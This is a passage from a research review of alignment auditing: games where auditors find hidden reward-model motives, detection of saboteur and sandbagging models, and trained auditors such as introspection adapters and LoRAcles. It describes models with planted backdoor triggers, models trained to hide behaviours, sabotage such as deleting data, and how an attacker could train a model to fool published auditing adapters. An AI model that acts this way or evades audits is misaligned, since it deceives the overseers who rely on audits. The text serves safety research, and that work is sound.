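In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with the reward-model motive, this time without the training data. They tested natural language autoencoders, which translate a model's activations into English, on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They built the auditor agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the original game.

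According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with the translations uncovered the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without them, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the translations of its activations, and found the habit labelled as a known bias of reward models. These rates can't be compared with the investigator's 13% in 2025, because the agent, its software and the grading rules were different.

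This result supports Hubinger's bet on internals more than AuditBench does, mainly because the two tests measure different things. AuditBench tests whether an auditor can find out what a model does. A suitable prompt can bring out each behaviour, so a tool that writes many varied prompts has an advantage. In the other game, the auditor has to explain why the model behaves as it does. An agent can collect many chocolate recipes without learning that the model is trying to please a reward model, and the translations helped it make that connection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the translations helped an agent explain the odd behaviours it had discovered, but did not significantly increase how many it discovered.

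Neither test includes the case that worried Hubinger most, a model whose bad behaviour no tester can trigger. The auditor in the May 2026 game could trigger the strange habits at will and only had to explain them.

The result has other limits. Agents with the translations still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers had to read the right layer of the network, since translations from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. The translations also contain invented details, so an auditor has to look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means. The target was trained on documents that explicitly described its biases, and a motive that no document spelled out might be harder to translate. In further runs, some agents could search only the early training data, which contained those documents. These agents did well with search alone, and the translations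 didn't help them. The translations did raise the win rate of agents that could search all of the training data.

### Telling saboteurs from harmless models

In all of these games, the auditor knows that something is wrong with the model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), which Hubinger also co-authored, removed that assumption. The team prepared five versions of a Claude model. Three sabotaged Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were harmless. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a human auditor who did not know which was which then had two hours to judge them.

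The auditor classified all five models correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two harmless models. The agent's own reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. As with the ten pooled reports, the agents had gathered the evidence but failed to pick it out.

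The test was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. But the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out than usual. Next to a released model, all three would have stood out by their scores alone.

Auditors did much worse in a British game from 2025, where they had to pick out models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Sheshadri and colleagues note that black-box access was not enough to identify those models.

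### Is the score worth chasing?

Soon after the agents report, Marks argued that alignment auditing could become a field that measures its progress with a number. Researchers who design neural networks can check how well a new design predicts text for a given amount of computing power, while alignment researchers mostly have to judge their work by how a few prominent people receive it. Marks proposed that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise the success rate of auditing agents on a standard set of games. For example, someone with a method for comparing models before and after training would give it to an agent and see whether the agent wins more often.

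A critic replied that important science usually produces new concepts, which cannot be scored against the old ones, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it draws people toward the wrong work. Marks agreed that bad metrics do harm but thought this one could become good. It would first need many more games, since at the time there was only one high-quality game for open-ended audits.

Another commenter doubted that small gains would matter much. They argued that a method tends to work almost always or almost never on a particular target, so it is more important to find targets that defeat every known method, and then a method that clearly beats them. AuditBench's results partly support this. The agent, using chat alone, identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but almost never noticed the favouritism toward Anthropic researchers. An average of 35.5%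 therefore depends heavily on which behaviours the designers included.

Another common doubt about Marks's score is whether planted flaws are like natural ones. *AuditBench* acknowledges that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make its targets easier to audit than models whose flaws arose naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a later paper on testing explanations of model behaviour, also says it is unclear whether a tool's gains in these games carry over to natural behaviour. Marks shared the concern and suggested auditing models that companies had already released, such as a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for flattering its users. The problems discovered after release would serve as the answer key, which would therefore contain natural flaws, but only those that somebody had already noticed.

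## Models trained to report what was changed in another model

The agents in these games were general-purpose language models with extra tools. Hubinger ultimately wanted a model trained specifically to audit. He thought the machine learning of 2021 could already produce one, although he expected the first automated auditors to do much worse than people.

### Hubinger's design

Hubinger suggested starting with models that help a human auditor with single tasks, such as describing what a particular neuron does. He then sketched how to train a full auditor:

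1. Take a language model whose weights are available, such as GPT-J.
2. Give it an interface to the target model. The simplest one shows the auditor what the target writes on a fixed set of prompts, though clever attacks would get past this. Another turns the target's weights into special tokens (tokens are the units in which a language model takes in text), much as the image generator DALL-E handles pictures. A model has far too many weights for this, so the interface might include only the most important neurons.
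3. Fine-tune the auditor on many pairs of an altered model and the correct audit.
4. Once the audits are reasonable, have people score them, since human judgement is richer than a measure of closeness to one prepared answer.

In Hubinger's simplest version, researchers fine-tune many models on different datasets and train the auditor to state what kind of data each one was trained on. He feared that fine-tuning so many models would take too much computing power, and suggested editing weights by hand to save some of it. But the auditor might then memorise what the unaltered model looks like and spot the weights that differ. To prevent this, he recommended using several quite different models or making larger changes. He also proposed testing the auditor on a model that has actually been fine-tuned, where an auditor that relies on memorisation should fail.

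Later researchers used adapters, also called LoRAs, to reduce the resources needed. An adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Its rank measures how complicated a change it can make. Researchers can train thousands of low-rank adapters for the same model, called the base model.

### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes an altered model describe its own alteration. They modelled the task on earlier work in which models answer questions about activations. Their training set consists of triplets (*M*ᵢ, *q*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *M*ᵢ is an altered version of the base model *M*, *q*ᵢ is a question about the change, and *y*ᵢ is the correct answer. Training looks for the adapter *A* that minimises

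*L*(*A*) = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ Σₜ log *P*(*y*ᵢₜ | *c*ᵢₜ ; *M*ᵢ ⊕ *A*).

Here *n* is the number of triplets, *y*ᵢₜ is the *t*-th token of the correct answer, and *c*ᵢₜ is the question followed by the answer tokens before *y*ᵢₜ. *M*ᵢ ⊕ *A* is the altered model with the adapter attached, and *P* is the probability it gives to the correct next token. The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. Training changes only *A*, and the same *A* has to work for every altered model.

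In the main test, each altered model was trained to bring up a particular topic only after a trigger. One mentioned the NBA, the American basketball league, only if the user's message began with "Your SEP code is 432". The team trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and asked 100 new ones what topic they had been trained on. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5. Without the adapter, answers to the same question averaged 1.21, and another model's guesses after 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character, a type of trigger that was not in its training data.

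It also worked on models that the team had fine-tuned in full, very well for Gemma3-4B and less well for Qwen3-4B. It therefore largely passes Hubinger's check for memorisation. That check catches an auditor that looks for a few edited weights, but it is weaker than he hoped because it misses one whose skill applies only to descendants of a single base model.

A different adapter learned to summarise news. Each of its target models had been trained on 100 invented stories about one event, such as a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and the adapter had to recover the headline. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. But neither adapter could do the other's task. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on news, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics.

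Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the three-digit trigger instead of the topic. It got none of 100 right on any of five base models, which is no better than guessing. They suspect that triggers are inherently harder to recover than behaviours, and compare the problem to a short program that returns "yes" only if a scrambled form of the input matches a stored code. As in the RSA-2048 example, a reader can see what the program may do without being able to make it happen. The topic adapter therefore did what Hubinger most wanted from an auditor, though on a very small scale, because there are only a thousand three-digit codes and a tester who knew the format could try them all.

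### Introspection adapters and the dishonest mechanic

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built directly on this method in *Introspection Adapters*. They used a larger base model (Llama 3.3 70B) and a much wider range of behaviours, and added a refinement stage. They considered the larger model the most important change.

One of their examples is a car mechanic who plays down safety problems. In the first phase, the team instructs a model to behave this way, collects its answers, and has a language model judge discard those that don't show the behaviour. They fine-tune a copy of the base model on the rest, which puts the behaviour in its weights. They also write the correct audit in the first person, along the lines of "I play down car safety problems". They do the same for hundreds of other behaviours, such as bringing up tidal pools in every context.

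In the second phase, they freeze the mechanic model, attach the introspection adapter, and ask a general question, such as whether the model has any unsafe behaviours. Training uses essentially the same loss as before and adjusts the adapter to make the correct audit more likely. They also train the same adapter on the tidal-pool model and all the others.

The refinement stage uses a tenth of the behaviours, which the team holds back from the second phase. If the mechanic were among them, the adapter would produce many reports about it, and a judge would score each from 1 to 10. A report about careless brake advice might get an 8, a bland statement about trying to be helpful a 3, and an invented habit a 1. Direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then trains the adapter to produce more accurate reports. This resembles Hubinger's fourth step,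 except that a language model does the scoring instead of humans. An auditor can then attach the finished adapter to a new model and ask it the same general questions.

With this adapter as an extra tool, AuditBench's agent succeeded in 59% of its audits. Shenoy and colleagues compared this with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, the best black-box tool in the revised AuditBench paper by Sheshadri and colleagues reached 58.0%. The adapter's lead over that tool is about one point, which chance could easily produce with 896 audits per tool.

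With the adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models gave at least one correct description when the team questioned them directly. The standard for a correct description was fairly loose. For a model that writes overly long answers, the judge was instructed to accept "I have issues with response length", which omits whether the answers are too long or too short. Hubinger's imagined judge gave only a medium-low score for a similar omission in the political example.

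The adapter was less successful at explaining behaviour. With the adapter attached, the copy of the reward-pleasing model reported 16 of the 52 planted habits over 100 questions, compared with 2 without it, but it never reported the aim behind them. Each model in the adapter's training set had only one behaviour to report, so training did not teach the adapter to look for a common reason behind many habits.

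The adapter also tended to miss the conditions that set off a behaviour. The team trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. A summary of the adapter's reports, limited to five guesses, identified the loss of refusals 57.8% of the time, but the reports never mentioned the cipher. The team also tested a version of the adapter on the two deliberately underperforming models from the British game of 2025. Its answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance 33.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models without that flaw. The descriptions were mostly copied from its training examples, with passwords and question categories that didn't apply. This is weak evidence because the team had no harmless Llama models for comparison.

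Some of the success seems to come from knowledge the altered models already have. In Qwen3-14B, adding one trained vector at a single layer made correct reports 2.38 times as common. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mainly brings out latent self-knowledge.

The adapters also memorise, though in a different way from the one Hubinger warned about. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, trained one on 520 altered versions of Qwen3-14B and found that it quickly memorised them, after which its results on AuditBench stopped improving. To address this, they average the weights of two altered models and train the adapter to describe both behaviours, which gives new training examples without any further fine-tuning of target models. The share of correct answers on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, from roughly 15% to 20%, but by only 0.36 points on the hardest group of targets.

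### Weights as the auditor's input

In the previous two methods, the altered model reports on its own changes. *LoRAcles* (2026) introduces separate auditors that take an adapter's weights as input and never run the altered model. Of the three methods, this is closest to Hubinger's idea of encoding weights as special tokens. The training is also close to the simplest version he proposed. Researchers train many adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then train the auditor to answer questions about those documents from the weights alone.

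The documentation of one released version, *LoRAcle*, explains how the weights get in. An adapter changes each weight matrix by some amount Δ*W*, which a standard technique called singular value decomposition splits into a sum:

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction *v* in the matrix's input and writes one direction *u* into its output. The number σ is the term's strength, and the strongest terms come first. The software keeps the 16 strongest directions for each of seven types of matrix in each of 48 layers, for a total of 16 × 7 × 48 = 5,376 "direction tokens".

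The auditor is a copy of the base model with its own trained adapter. Its prompt contains 5,376 placeholders, and near the start of the network the software changes the activation *h* at each placeholder to

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖*d*,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of the activation and *d* is one of the directions, scaled to length 1. The rest of the network processes these altered activations together with the auditor's question.

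The developers used 181 adapters the auditor hadn't seen to check that it uses this input. Its average loss on the correct answers was 1.80 with the right direction tokens, 2.49 with random ones and 2.68 with those of another adapter. The other adapter's tokens gave a higher loss than random ones because the auditor described what that adapter's weights contained. The auditor usually got the topic right but sometimes attached the wrong name to a fact.

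*LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench, with steady improvement as the number of training adapters grows to 100,000. It also reports the first real success at describing triggers that depend on meaning rather than a fixed string. However, the auditors often make things up and find only the most prominent changes. For a version built on Qwen3-14B, ceselder's *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)* reports a 48.2% success rate on AuditBench when one correct answer out of six counts as a success, but only 13.1% of individual answers were correct. The 48.2% probably overstates the version's performance, since ceselder chose the training checkpoint where this score peaked.

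### Using the difference without a trained auditor

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* (2026) tests a simpler method. It keeps only the strongest term of each Δ*W*, attaches this reduced change to the base model, and asks the resulting model about its quirks. An agent that read 15 answers and made ten guesses succeeded on 85–98% of the AuditBench models trained on documents, but on only 18–38% of those trained on example conversations. The method may work because the strongest term encodes the planted behaviour while the weaker ones encode the training against confession, but this is unproven. AuditBench also suits the method because each model has just one hidden behaviour.

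On the reward-pleasing model, the agent learned nothing from the strongest term alone. With three terms, it identified only 3 of the 52 habits, but it began to suspect that reward models had caused them. The introspection adapter never reported this cause.

### Under the rules of the game

All three trained auditors depend on the original model, which Hubinger's auditor doesn't get. The first two methods need many altered versions of the same base model for training, and LoRAcles need the weight difference. *LoRAcle* warns that its direction tokens are meaningless for any other base model. Goel and colleagues noted that their task differs from Anthropic's 2025 game in the same way. These methods openly rely on what Hubinger treated as cheating. He also recommended training one auditor across several quite different models, which none of them does.

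This hardly matters for some real audits. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model has the original, and Boëlle and colleagues point out that developers make many altered versions of each expensive base model. One auditor could check them all. But it would look for what somebody changed, whereas Hubinger's auditor has to find how a model departs from a specification. The weight difference doesn't contain flaws that were already in the base model.

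One experiment suggests a way to audit a model without a trusted original. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models, treated each as the base model, and trained an adapter on further altered versions of it. The adapter never trained on the original hidden behaviour but still reported it in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when a later change introduced the behaviour. Hubinger's rules would seem to allow this method, since the auditor can make altered copies of the target without seeing its predecessor. The success rate is low and the test covered only two behaviours, but the result suggests that auditors may eventually depend less on the original. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) describes another option, a black-box method that exaggerates the differences between a model's word choices and those of a reference model. The reference can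 be a model with a safety prompt instead of the original.

False reports look easier to fix. When the team attached an introspection adapter to the unaltered base model, the adapter often described behaviours from its training set that the model did not have. This is a worse form of the false-positive objection, because the reported flaws aren't real. Every model in the training set had something to report, so the adapter had no examples where the right answer was "nothing". Adding such examples is an obvious next step. In a side experiment, an adapter also trained on yes-or-no questions was right more than 90% of the time about whether a model had a given behaviour.

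It is much less clear how these auditors would fare against an attacker who prepares for them. AuditBench's developers trained its models to resist ordinary questioning, and the British team tried to evade other detection methods, but neither had an introspection adapter to train against. In Hubinger's game, the attacker knows the auditor's method. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapters, so an attacker could attach one to a target and train the target until its reports sound harmless. Boëlle and colleagues mention that an auditor could keep its adapter secret, which might help in practice but would make the game an easier test.

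Self-reports are also harder to trust when they come from the deceptive models that worried Hubinger, because the suspect model does most of the computation behind the report. The adapter changes how the model answers, but no experiment has shown that it would make a model reveal a goal it was actively hiding. LoRAcles avoid this problem by never running the suspect model, although an attacker could still try to make a harmful change look harmless in the weights.
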